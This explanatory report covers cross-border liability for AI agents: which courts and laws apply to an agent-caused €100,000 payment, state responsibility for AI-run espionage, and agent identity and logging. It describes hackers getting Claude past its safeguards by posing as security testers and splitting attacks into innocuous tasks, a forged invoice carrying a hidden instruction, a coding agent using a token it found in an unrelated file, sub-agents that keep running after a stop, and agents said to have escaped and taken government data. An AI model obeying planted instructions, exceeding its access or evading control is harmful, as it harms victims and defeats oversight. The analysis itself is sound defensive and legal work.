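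Under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, a US federal court can order a person or company in its district to provide evidence for a case before a foreign court. The buyer could sue in Ireland and ask a federal court in California to order the model developer to provide its records, without suing the developer. But in 2022 the US Supreme Court held that section 1782 does not cover private commercial arbitration abroad. An arbitration clause could therefore prevent the buyer from getting the best evidence of what the model received.

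Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to order many communications and hosting companies in another to hand over data for a criminal investigation, normally within ten days. Such an order could help identify the thief who sent a forged invoice, but it would not help in a civil dispute over which firm was careless.

### Will another country enforce the judgment?

EU countries recognize each other's court judgments, according to the European Parliament's *Jurisdiction, recognition and enforcement of judgments in civil and commercial matters* (2012). If a French court orders the Irish firm to pay, the buyer can generally enforce the order in Ireland without a new trial.

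Without a treaty that covers the judgment, Singapore courts generally enforce a foreign order to pay only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or submitted to its courts. A Singapore firm that ignored a French lawsuit might therefore avoid enforcement at home. But the French judgment would still be valid in the rest of the EU, so the buyer might be able to seize fees that the Irish firm owed the Singapore firm.

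A contract clause that chooses a court or arbitration can remove this obstacle. Singapore and the EU are both parties to the Hague Choice of Court Convention of 2005, which requires countries to enforce most judgments from a court that two businesses chose as the only one for their disputes. The United States has signed that convention but not ratified it, and state law mostly determines whether US courts enforce foreign judgments. Arbitration awards are enforceable in more countries. Under the New York Convention of 1958, France, Ireland, Singapore, the United States and more than 160 other countries enforce them, with limited exceptions.

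### The payment case in four countries

Suppose the Irish firm's cap is valid, its terms choose Irish courts, and the Singapore firm carelessly approved the account. The Singapore firm's own terms contain no cap, and the buyer did nothing wrong. The buyer's prospects might look like this:

| Court | Main defendant | Law | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Irish firm | Irish law, which the contract chose | €6,000, easy to collect |
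| France | Singapore firm | French law, if the damage occurred in France | €100,000, hard to collect in Singapore |
| Singapore | Singapore firm | Singapore law and possibly a second country's | €100,000 if the firm owed the buyer a duty, easy to collect |
| California | US model developer | Whichever law California's rules select | Probably nothing |

The French route offers the law most favourable to the buyer, because France has no general bar on negligence claims for purely financial losses. The Singapore route gives the buyer access to the money. Singapore courts use the same basic test for a duty of care for financial and physical losses, so the buyer could argue that a firm which checks accounts for others must expect them to rely on it. If the wrong happened outside Singapore, the buyer would normally have to show that it was unlawful under both Singapore law and the law of the place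 where it happened.

A California court would have jurisdiction over a developer headquartered there, but little reason to keep the case. US judges can decline a case that would be better heard abroad, and they give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of court. If California law applied, its usual rule against negligence claims for purely financial losses would be another obstacle.

Ireland is the best place to sue both companies together. Irish courts can sometimes add a foreign company to a claim against an Irish one if the foreign company is a proper party to that claim. One judge could then hear how the two agents misunderstood each other, which would avoid an Irish judge blaming the Singapore firm while a Singapore judge blames the Irish one. The buyer would still face the problem of enforcing an Irish judgment in Singapore.

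If the Irish firm pays, it may want to recover some of the money from the Singapore firm. Under EU rules, its right to a contribution depends on the law that governed its own debt to the buyer, which here is Irish law. The contract between the two firms may override this.

### A local defendant for a foreign product

An injured consumer in the EU may never need to sue abroad. When a foreign manufacturer's product is defective, the EU's new Product Liability Directive also makes certain local businesses liable:

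- The **importer**, which first places the foreign product on the EU market.
- The **authorised representative**, which has the manufacturer's written mandate to carry out particular tasks for it in the EU.
- The **fulfilment service provider**, which handles at least two of storage, packaging, addressing and dispatch. It is liable only if there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU.

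If the injured person cannot identify any liable business in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names such a business or its own supplier within a month of being asked. An online marketplace can also be liable if it gives consumers the impression that it is the seller.

These rules work well for a delivery robot from Shenzhen, which somebody has to import and store, but less well for an agent that a family in Lyon uses through a US company's website. In the agent's case, nobody stores or dispatches anything and there may be no separate importer, so the most likely local defendant is the company's authorised representative, if it has one.

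The EU AI Act may supply that representative. It already requires most non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint one, and it will require the same of non-EU providers of high-risk systems once its delayed high-risk rules apply. Such a representative seems to fit the Directive's definition because it holds a written mandate for particular tasks, but no court has confirmed this. A representative with a small office and no insurance would also be a poor source of compensation. Some large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, contract with many European customers through their own Irish companies, which consumers can sue within the EU.

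### The AI Act's reach and the withdrawn directive

The AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to deployers in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when their systems' output is used in the EU. The Singapore firm's reply, "account valid", led an Irish firm's agent to make a French company's payment, so the Act may well apply to the Singapore firm. The firm's best argument is that it did not intend its output to be used in the EU, because the Act's preamble refers to output "intended to be used" there. That argument would be weak if the firm had been billing an Irish customer for months.

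The Act's wide reach does little to help the buyer, because an agent that pays suppliers is not normally a high-risk system and few of the Act's duties apply to it. The Act also does not set out which court hears a private claim or which country's law governs it. If a company broke one of the Act's rules, a claimant could use that as evidence of fault under national law.

The AI Liability Directive would have made that step easier, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it expected no agreement on it. Under the directive, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved a relevant breach of duty, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output.

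The withdrawal left fault-based claims to 27 national systems, which differ greatly in how they treat a business that loses only money. French law compensates such losses when they result from ordinary carelessness. German law generally compensates them only if the defendant broke a contract, violated a law meant to protect the victim or caused the loss intentionally. The withdrawn proposal would have left these differences in place, because it dealt with proof and not with which losses can be compensated. It also had no rules on jurisdiction or applicable law, so claimants would still have depended on Brussels I and Rome II.

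### Will there be international rules?

Pinheiro (2026), in *Law Applicable to International AI Torts, A Note on a Forthcoming Contribution*, observes that existing EU instruments already address most of the choice-of-law questions that AI torts raise in Portugal and Germany. That seems right for the EU's internal market, where two courts should at least start from the same rule. That shared rule does not help when one of the courts is in Singapore or California.

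The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) is the natural place to negotiate wider rules, but it has barely started on AI. HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026) lists open problems, such as how to locate the parties to an automated contract that does not choose a court or a law. It adds that UNCITRAL's model law, the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive all leave such questions unanswered. In March 2026, HCCH's member countries told its staff to keep monitoring AI and automated contracting, according to HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026).

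A more advanced Hague project could help sooner, although it is not about AI. A working group has drafted a convention on parallel proceedings, where courts in different countries hear the same or related disputes. Brussels I lets an EU court pause its case if a court outside the EU was already hearing the same one, but nothing obliges the Singapore court to do the same. Member countries will decide in 2027 whether to take the draft further, and the next negotiating meeting would be in October or November that year.

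## When does an AI agent's act count as the act of a state?

If the thief behind the forged invoice worked for a government, the buyer would have even less chance of recovering its money in court, because states are usually immune from lawsuits in other countries. The buyer's own government could still hold the other state responsible under international law if it showed that the theft counted as an act of that state and broke one of that state's international obligations. Governments now also face the question of when spying counts as an act of a state, because hackers with suspected links to states have handed most of their work to AI agents.

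### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Hackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002.

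The hackers built a system in which Claude was the orchestrator and passed small technical tasks to sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers told Claude they worked for security firms that were testing defences. An attack went roughly like this:

1. A person entered a target.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems, found a weakness and wrote code to exploit it. In one example this took one to four hours.
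3. A person reviewed the findings for two to ten minutes and approved the break-in.
4. Claude broke in, collected login details and tested what they opened. A person had to authorise access to particularly sensitive systems.
5. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value, and a person approved the final selection of data to steal.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Because people chose the targets and approved the break-ins, the attacks were legally theirs, however large Claude's share of the work was. The remaining legal question is whether those people acted for China.

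### The rules on state responsibility

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual rules in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it as law. Brazil stated in 2021 that these rules also cover cyber operations because no special rules exist for them, according to CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre that collects national positions.

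An act counts as a state's own in four main situations:

- **State organs (article 4).** The acts of an army, a police force or an intelligence agency are acts of the state. Under article 7, that includes official acts that exceed the organ's authority or break its orders.
- **Bodies with public powers (article 5).** If a law lets a private company run prisons, the state answers for how the company uses that power.
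- **Instructions, direction or control (article 8).** The state answers for private people who carry out an act on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- **Adoption (article 11).** Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act, but held that the continuing occupation became one when Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to maintain it.

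Adoption will rarely matter for spying, because governments deny that they spy. A state does not acknowledge a theft as its own just by reading the stolen files, even though it benefits from the theft.

### How much control is enough?

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped to select their targets. The ICJ held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that this did not make the contras' abuses US acts. That would have required the United States to have "effective control" of the operations in which they happened. The court did attribute the mining of Nicaraguan harbours to the United States, because the people who laid the mines were in its pay and followed its instructions.

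The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal used a looser test in *Tadić* (1999). Some charges against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army had been fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf. The tribunal held that "overall control" was enough for an organised group with a hierarchy. A state has that control if it finances or equips the group and also helps to plan its military activity, even if it never orders a particular attack. The ICJ rejected this test for state responsibility in 2007, so effective control is the safer guide.

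Suppose an intelligence agency pays a hacking group, helps it plan a year-long campaign and lets it choose its victims. The agency has overall control of the group, but probably not effective control of any particular break-in.

AI agents could also make the looser test less useful. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that the 2025 campaign would have needed about ten people without AI, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. If one freelancer with a hundred agents replaces a team, a state has no organised group to control. For acts by individuals, the *Tadić* tribunal required specific instructions or later approval, so an accuser would still have to prove one of these.

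### A military unit, a contractor and a state-backed group

| Who runs the agent | Likely rule | What an accuser has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Military unit | Article 4 | The unit ran the agent in its official capacity |
| Contractor | Article 8, or article 5 if a law gives it public powers | The state instructed or controlled the operation, or the contractor was using those powers |
| State-backed group with a public model | Article 4 if the group belongs to a state agency, otherwise usually article 8 | How the group is connected to the state, and under article 8 how the state was involved in this operation |

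An agent run by a military unit is the easiest case. Suppose a unit tells its agent to copy a foreign ministry's emails, and the agent also shuts down a hospital on the same network. The shutdown is the state's act, because the unit was doing its job when it launched the agent. The state would be responsible for a soldier who disobeyed orders and shut down the hospital, and it should not escape that responsibility by replacing the soldier with software.

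Attribution is harder when the agent belongs to a contractor. Opinio Juris' *Error 404 Responsibility Not Found Evidentiary Dilemmas in Attributing Cyber Operations* says that a state's instructions can be enough by themselves, as when it hires a private company for cyber defence. If the company goes beyond its instructions, the International Law Commission asks whether the extra act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If an agent sent to copy emails from a network also shuts down a hospital that shares the network, the shutdown looks incidental. Using the same access to rob a bank would clearly go beyond the mission. The limits of the instructions matter less if the state effectively controlled the operation, because it is then responsible even for acts that ignored particular orders.

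When a group misuses a public model, the developer's nationality does not make its home state responsible. Anthropic is a private US company, and nobody alleges that the US government ordered the 2025 attacks. The phrase "state-sponsored" is also too vague to establish legal responsibility, because it can describe intelligence officers, hired contractors or criminals whom a government merely tolerates. Anthropic's report does not specify which of these GTG-1002 was.

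### What counts as an instruction when the agent picks the target?

Article 8 covers a "person or group of persons", so an AI agent cannot receive instructions in the legal sense. A lawyer has to ask what the state told the person who ran the agent. That question was fairly simple in the 2025 campaign, where people chose the targets. It would be harder if a state told a contractor to "find out what our rivals know about drones" and the contractor's agent chose forty companies to break into.

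Mačák, a scholar of international law, argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards in article 8. On that reading, a broad goal might be too vague to count as an instruction to attack a particular company, but continuing guidance on what to look for could still count as direction. In *Sovereignty, Intervention, and Autonomous Cyber Capabilities*, Michael Schmitt starts from the ordinary rules and asks whether a state organ or a group acting for the state conducted the operation, which keeps the focus on the people behind the agent.

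*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a framework in which the act of deploying a system triggers responsibility. It treats whose system carried out the operation, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as separate questions, and a finding on one does not settle the others. The framework works well when an agent chooses its own targets, because whoever deployed it accepted that it would choose. But proving who deployed the system is difficult, because the framework relies on a documented authorisation, which a state running a covert operation will not provide.

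Some scholars would treat a fully autonomous weapon like a state organ if it could change its own rules of operation. The state would then be responsible for everything the weapon did in that role, including acts nobody had ordered. This approach seems unnecessary for today's agents, since a person still decides to launch them. Applying it to a contractor's agent could also go too far, because the state would bear more responsibility for the software's acts than for the contractor's.

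International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) puts more weight on effects, causation and foreseeability. These help to decide whether harm is closely enough connected to a state's conduct, but they cannot replace a link to the state, because a private company can cause foreseeable harm abroad without acting for any government.

The most sensible approach combines the focus on deployment with the commission's test for excess. A state that orders an operation and lets an agent choose the victims should be responsible for any choice that serves the mission, even a surprising one. The accuser must still prove a breach. International law does not generally prohibit peacetime espionage, so China might not have violated it even if it ordered the whole campaign. Some governments argue that breaking into computers on another state's territory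 violates its sovereignty, but the UK doubts that such a rule exists.

### What did Anthropic's evidence show?

Technical attribution links an operation to particular computers, people or groups. Political attribution is a government's decision to blame another state, usually in public. Legal attribution applies the rules above. Estonia's official position, in CCDCOE's collection, is that attribution is "a national political decision based on technical and legal considerations".

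Anthropic's finding was a technical attribution by a private company, which held it "with high confidence". As The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted, the report did not disclose how the company had identified the hackers. Klein later gave CyberScoop several reasons:

- The hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups.
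- Their targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security.
- They mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday.

He added that he could not reveal everything. The overlap could be the strongest of these reasons, but outsiders cannot check it without the details. Office hours are weak evidence, because they fit many private employees and are easy to fake. Article 8 would require establishing who gave the orders, but the choice of targets only suggests who would want the data.

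Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' server addresses, which other victims could look for. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray contrasts the report with a government advisory on Chinese hacking that published such information. Tiffany Saade of Cisco found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, but a simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the work.

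Asked about the accusation the next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian was not familiar with the specifics but rejected "groundless accusations" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). Two months earlier, the ministry had accused the United States and its allies of spreading disinformation over a joint advisory that named three entities (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies*, 2025). Because China rejects accusations whether or not they are detailed, its denial does little to help judge Anthropic's evidence.

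No court is likely to settle the matter, because the ICJ can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. The UK and the United States also maintain that international law does not oblige them to publish their evidence. But if a state blames the wrong state and takes countermeasures (acts that would otherwise be unlawful) against it, it breaks international law itself.

### Shared tools in the cases of 2026

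Investigators have often treated a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that this inference is no longer reliable, because agents let individuals run campaigns that recently needed skilled teams. For its main espionage case, in which hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, Anthropic relied on other clues. One operator spoke Russian, the group concentrated on Ukrainian officials and drone technology, and the evidence fitted public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. The US and UK governments have attributed that group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. If they are right, article 4 applies and nobody has to prove who instructed the hackers.

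In another case, the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held operators' logs and victims' source code. The attackers had used Claude Code and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, against governments and financial firms. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) attributes the campaign to "Chinese actors", which is not an accusation against the Chinese state.

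Artex, a publicly released hacking tool that runs AI agents, makes the difference clearer. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports that the security firm CrowdStrike linked a Chinese state-backed group, Vapor Panda, to attacks with Artex on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. About 140 were confirmed or probable break-ins within 11 days. CrowdStrike saw the tool run more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person at a keyboard. The *Nicaragua* test requires the state to have effective control of the operation, which it can have by choosing the targets and deciding when to stop, even though no government could approve each command at that rate.

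In December, US officials told *The New York Times* that hackers tied to China had most likely used Artex to breach systems used by the CIA and FBI. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) adds that a Chinese engineer released Artex as a defensive tool, and that copies kept circulating after the engineer withdrew the code. Neither the engineer's nationality nor the use of Artex therefore proves that China ordered an attack. The officials' comments were also weaker than a formal accusation. The White House, the FBI and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment (AsiaOne, 2026, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*).

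### The duty not to allow attacks knowingly

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop hackers it does not control. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who laid the mines, but in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court explained that every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights.

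Governments disagree about whether this duty, often called due diligence, binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that it does. The UK and Israel doubt that states have established such a rule, partly because a 2015 UN report listed similar conduct among voluntary norms. *Corfu Channel* stated a general principle, and the sceptics have not given a strong reason to exempt computers from it, though they are right that state practice specific to cyberspace is lacking.

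The due diligence duty matters most when an accuser can prove that a state knew about the conduct but not that it controlled it. In September 2026, US agencies accused Chinese AI developers of extracting capabilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to La Nación's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026). Awareness would not make the developers' conduct China's own act under article 8. It could support a due diligence claim, but only if the extraction violated the rights of the United States as a state. That is doubtful because the dispute is about companies' technology.

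In a hacking case, a victim's government could give the host state the necessary knowledge by sending it a list of server addresses. China's inaction would be harder to defend if it had received the addresses of the 13 Hong Kong servers. The duty requires only reasonable steps, so a state that investigated promptly but failed to catch the hackers would not have broken it.

The United States would owe the same duty for attacks run from computers on its territory. If OpenAI's escaped agents took data from Australian government websites, as California alleges, the intrusions would not be US acts, because OpenAI is a private company and no government official is known to have ordered them. To prove a breach of that duty, Australia would have to show that US officials knew about the intrusions in time to act. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts and notified the authorities,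 but when attackers run an open model on their own servers, the host state may learn of the attack only from the victims.

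## What can agent identities, signed permissions and logs prove?

Investigators often lack basic facts about an agent, such as whose it was, what it had permission to do and what it had received from other agents. Companies can record these facts in advance, using three kinds of record:

- **An agent identifier** is a unique label for one running agent, linked to a person or company that answers for it.
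- **A delegation record** shows who authorised the agent, what it may do and when its permission ends.
- **A handoff log** shows what each agent received, did and passed on.

Most designs protect these records with digital signatures. The holder of a secret key uses it to sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that secret key and that the file has not changed since. A valid signature does not show that the file's contents are true, or that the key's owner was the one who used it.

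### From the buyer to the checking agent

Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets an app into a user's account without the user's password. The app receives a token, a piece of data that works like a limited key. *AI Identity*, a 2026 review of identity standards for agents, warns that using OAuth unchanged encourages developers to take one of two bad shortcuts. If the agent reuses its user's own token, the website's records attribute the agent's actions to the user. If it has a general-purpose key with broad access, the records may not link its actions to any particular person.

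South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose three linked tokens instead. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the user signs a third that connects the two and sets limits. In the payment case this might work as follows, with steps 4 to 6 extending the design to a second agent:

1. The buyer's finance manager logs in with an identity provider, which issues a token identifying the manager.
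2. The provider registers the purchasing agent and issues a token that identifies it and the Irish firm.
3. The manager signs a delegation token with the agent's limits, an expiry date and an address where others can check whether the manager has cancelled it. It includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the first two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different agent.
4. The purchasing agent picks the Singapore firm's agent and signs a narrower permission for it, which includes a fingerprint of the manager's.
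5. The Singapore firm's software checks every signature and expiry date, and confirms that the second permission allows nothing the first did not.
6. Each firm logs what its agent received and returned, and signs its part of the log.

The permissions could narrow like this:

| | Purchasing agent | Checking agent |
|---|---|---|
| May read | Orders, invoices and the supplier list | One supplier's name and account number |
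| May pay | Up to €100,000, only to confirmed accounts | Nothing |
| May delegate | Checks of bank details | Nothing |
| Permission ends | After a week | After ten minutes |

If *P*₁ is the set of actions the manager allowed and *P*₂ is the set the purchasing agent passed on, the checking agent may take only actions that are in both:

Allowed = *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂

A thief who took over the checking agent could then approve a false account, but could not use that agent to send money or read the buyer's other invoices.

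South and colleagues advise writing the core limits as rules about files, accounts and tools, because ordinary software can enforce them. A rule such as "Pay only sensible invoices" is easier to write, but a language model would have to interpret "sensible". They suggest a model could translate the manager's plain instructions into strict rules for the manager to approve. However, the manager may stop reading the approval requests if there are too many.

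The second delegation, from one agent to another, has the least technical support. Newer "on-behalf-of" tokens list the user and the agent separately, but according to *AI Identity*, no widely deployed token format carries a full chain of permissions that outsiders can verify. An example token in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) also covers only one delegation, from a user to an email assistant. It identifies the user and the purpose, lasts 24 hours, and lets the assistant read and draft emails and view a calendar, but not send anything.

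### What today's protocols record

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed permissions to shopping. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported AP2's launch. That does not show how many purchases use the protocol.

The specification *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two signed "mandates". A Checkout Mandate proves to the shop that the agent may buy the items, and a Payment Mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them. If the user is present, they sign the final purchase. If they will be away, they sign limits in advance, and the agent later signs the purchase with its own key. The shop and the payment companies check the purchase against those limits with ordinary software, not a language model, then return signed receipts. The consent screen must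 not rely on a language model either, which makes it harder for an agent to show the user one purchase and submit another.

These records could settle some disputes quickly. If an agent told to buy 100 valves orders 1,000, the mandate would show whether the buyer had set a limit of 100. But the specification excludes dispute procedures and delegation between agents, so it does not yet cover the most difficult part of a combined system.

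The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A) do less to establish authority. MCP standardises tool calls and their results, while A2A standardises messages between agents and the status of tasks. An A2A agent's description can name the company that provides the agent, and both protocols support logins. But companies decide how long to keep the messages.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that such protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted that authority. For instance, the Singapore firm could verify the finance manager's signature and still not know whether the buyer's rules let that manager approve €100,000.

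OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for tracing what software does, has drafted standard labels so that different companies' agent logs can use the same terms. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists them as still in development. The standard entry for creating an agent has fields for the agent's ID, name, version and model, but not its owner. Message text is recorded only if developers choose to include it. Without it, a trace might show that the purchasing agent called the checking agent and how long the call took, but not the reply "account valid", which a court would most want to see.

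### How many agents lead back to an owner?

The AI Agent Index showed that few widely used agents identify themselves in a way that websites can check. There seems to be no comparable count of agents that keep usable logs. Srinivasan describes exchanges between agents as typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct, but gives no figures.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, cites the case of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals for more than 1.5 million agents. If there were no others, each principal had an average of 88 agents.

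Even a company that knows which of its own agents was at fault may be unable to tell who was answerable for it. Reid and colleagues describe three causes:

- Several people or agents share one account.
- An agent serves many people, and the log does not show whose task it was doing.
- The company's identity system does not link the agent to an accountable owner.

Reid and colleagues think mature standards can already fix all three. If the whole finance department uses the purchasing agent, for example, the buyer needs to log which employee requested each payment.

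Investigators need shared identifiers to join the logs of different companies. A marketplace can require these as a condition of entry, but nobody has the authority to require them from everyone on the open internet. Reid and colleagues compare this with the early problem of encrypting websites, which a free service called Let's Encrypt largely solved by issuing certificates automatically. Agents have no equivalent issuer that most companies trust, and an agent running on its owner's computer may have no issuer at all.

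Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping agents in controlled markets, away from the open internet and real financial systems, with a person verifying transactions before they affect the outside world. That would make agents easier to trace and might have saved the €100,000. But a buyer who needs real parts has to let payments leave the market, and having a person check each one would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

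### What would the records prove about the €100,000?

Even if all the records exist and every signature is valid, some of the most important questions remain open:

| Question | What the records show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agents were they? | The Irish and Singapore firms' | Whether someone had stolen a key |
| Who gave permission? | The buyer's finance manager | Whether the manager had authority to give it |
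| What did the agents exchange? | A request for a check, and the reply "account valid" | Whether "valid" meant that the supplier owned the account |
| Was there an attack? | Everything the purchasing agent read, including any forged invoice | Whether a hidden instruction caused the payment |
| Which error caused the loss? | The order of events | Which error was decisive, if any single one was |

The manager allowed payments only to "confirmed" accounts, so the firms would probably argue about what that word meant. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies agree on the meaning of such terms before their agents do business. If the permission had required proof that the supplier owned the account, the reply "account valid" would not have been enough. Ordinary software could then have blocked the payment, which would have helped the buyer more than a perfect record of the loss.

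In the forged-invoice version, an agent with genuine permission makes the payment, so the thief does not need to break any signature. A good log would preserve the invoice and its hidden instruction, but investigators would need other methods to determine whether that instruction changed what the agent did.

A signature from the supplier would be more useful here. AP2 requires the shop to sign the details of each purchase. If the buyer had accepted only invoices signed with a key it had already verified as the supplier's, the thief would have had to steal that key to produce a valid one.

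Signed logs can also contain false entries. Reid and colleagues note that signing an entry proves only that the company committed itself to that account, not that the action happened. That commitment is still valuable. If the Singapore firm had signed the reply itself, it could not later claim to have sent a warning instead, because the Irish firm could produce the original.

### Stolen keys and outdated permissions

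Someone who copies a token can often act in its owner's name. In the PocketOS case, the coding agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file, and a thief could have done the same. In September, the US standards agency NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers. They cover how organisations issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

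AP2 reduces this risk by tying permissions that users sign in advance to the agent's key, so a copied permission is useless without that key. This does not help if the thief controls the agent or the server that stores the key. The owner would then have to show that someone else had used the key, and a court might still find the owner careless if it had stored the key badly.

A permission can also be genuine but out of date. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

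The seller did nothing wrong and relied on a permission the company had given, so it would probably have a good argument for enforcing the deal. The company could have avoided the problem by making the agent check its authority again just before committing. Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final.

Cancelling a permission is harder when many outsiders may rely on it, because there may be no reliable way to notify them all. Permissions that expire quickly reduce the problem but work poorly for long-running agents. Sub-agents can also keep working after their orchestrator has stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend that orchestrators pass on the order to stop and that each sub-agent have a time limit in case the order never arrives.

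### Privacy, cost and recognition abroad

An identity provider that verifies an agent's tokens could learn a lot about where the agent's user shops, banks and sees a doctor. South and colleagues suggest using verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that let a user reveal only the facts a service needs. AP2 similarly shows each company only the limits relevant to its part of a purchase. A journalist might also have good reason to use an agent anonymously. An issuer could give the agent a pseudonym and disclose the journalist's identity only under a court order, but the journalist would have to trust the issuer.

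Logs create a similar conflict, because the messages that best explain a failure may contain customers' personal data. Companies could store the messages privately and give outsiders only a fingerprint of each one. If a court later ordered disclosure, the fingerprints would show whether anyone had changed the messages, but they could not restore deleted ones.

Storage is probably a small part of the cost of logging. If each task produced 10 megabytes of records, 100,000 tasks a month would produce one terabyte, which typically costs tens of dollars a month to store in the cloud. Connecting different companies' systems and protecting the logs would cost much more. Companies also have a legal reason not to keep detailed logs, which could become evidence against them. Voluntary logging may therefore be weakest at the companies whose logs a victim would most need.

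A digital signature can carry different legal weight in different countries. Under EU law, a company can obtain a "qualified" electronic seal from an approved provider. Courts in every member state presume that a file with this seal is unchanged and came from that company. The Irish firm could seal its logs this way, but a seal from a Singapore provider would not automatically create the same presumption. A French court could still consider that seal, because EU law bars courts from rejecting a seal as evidence merely because it is electronic or not qualified.

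In 2022, UNCITRAL adopted a model law under which countries would recognise foreign identity and signature services at least as reliable as their own. Like UNCITRAL's model law on automated contracts, it has no force until a country enacts it.

### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

According to Srinivasan, Singapore's January 2026 framework was the first from a government specifically for agentic AI. It advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and tie it to a supervising agent, a person or a department. It also advises that users not give an agent more access than they have themselves. Following these recommendations would prevent many of the failures that Reid and colleagues describe, but the framework is voluntary and mainly addresses what an organisation does with its own agents.

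NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity as a priority. Its cybersecurity centre took comments until 2 April on applying existing identity standards to agents. Pillsbury, a law firm, says the work could lead to a demonstration project and is not binding regulation, though such frameworks often influence regulators and government purchasing. NIST staff have since begun a series of articles. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

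PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the official Doug Cossa as saying that the US government has no unified system for establishing the identities of its own AI agents across agencies.

Many other organisations are writing standards. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, looked at two of the main internet standards bodies and found less direct duplication than one might expect. But standards that cover different parts of the problem help the French buyer only if both firms' systems can use them together.

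### Should registration and logging be compulsory?

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. The EU AI Act will require something similar for high-risk systems, whose providers and deployers must generally keep automatic logs for at least six months. That duty would not normally cover the purchasing agent.

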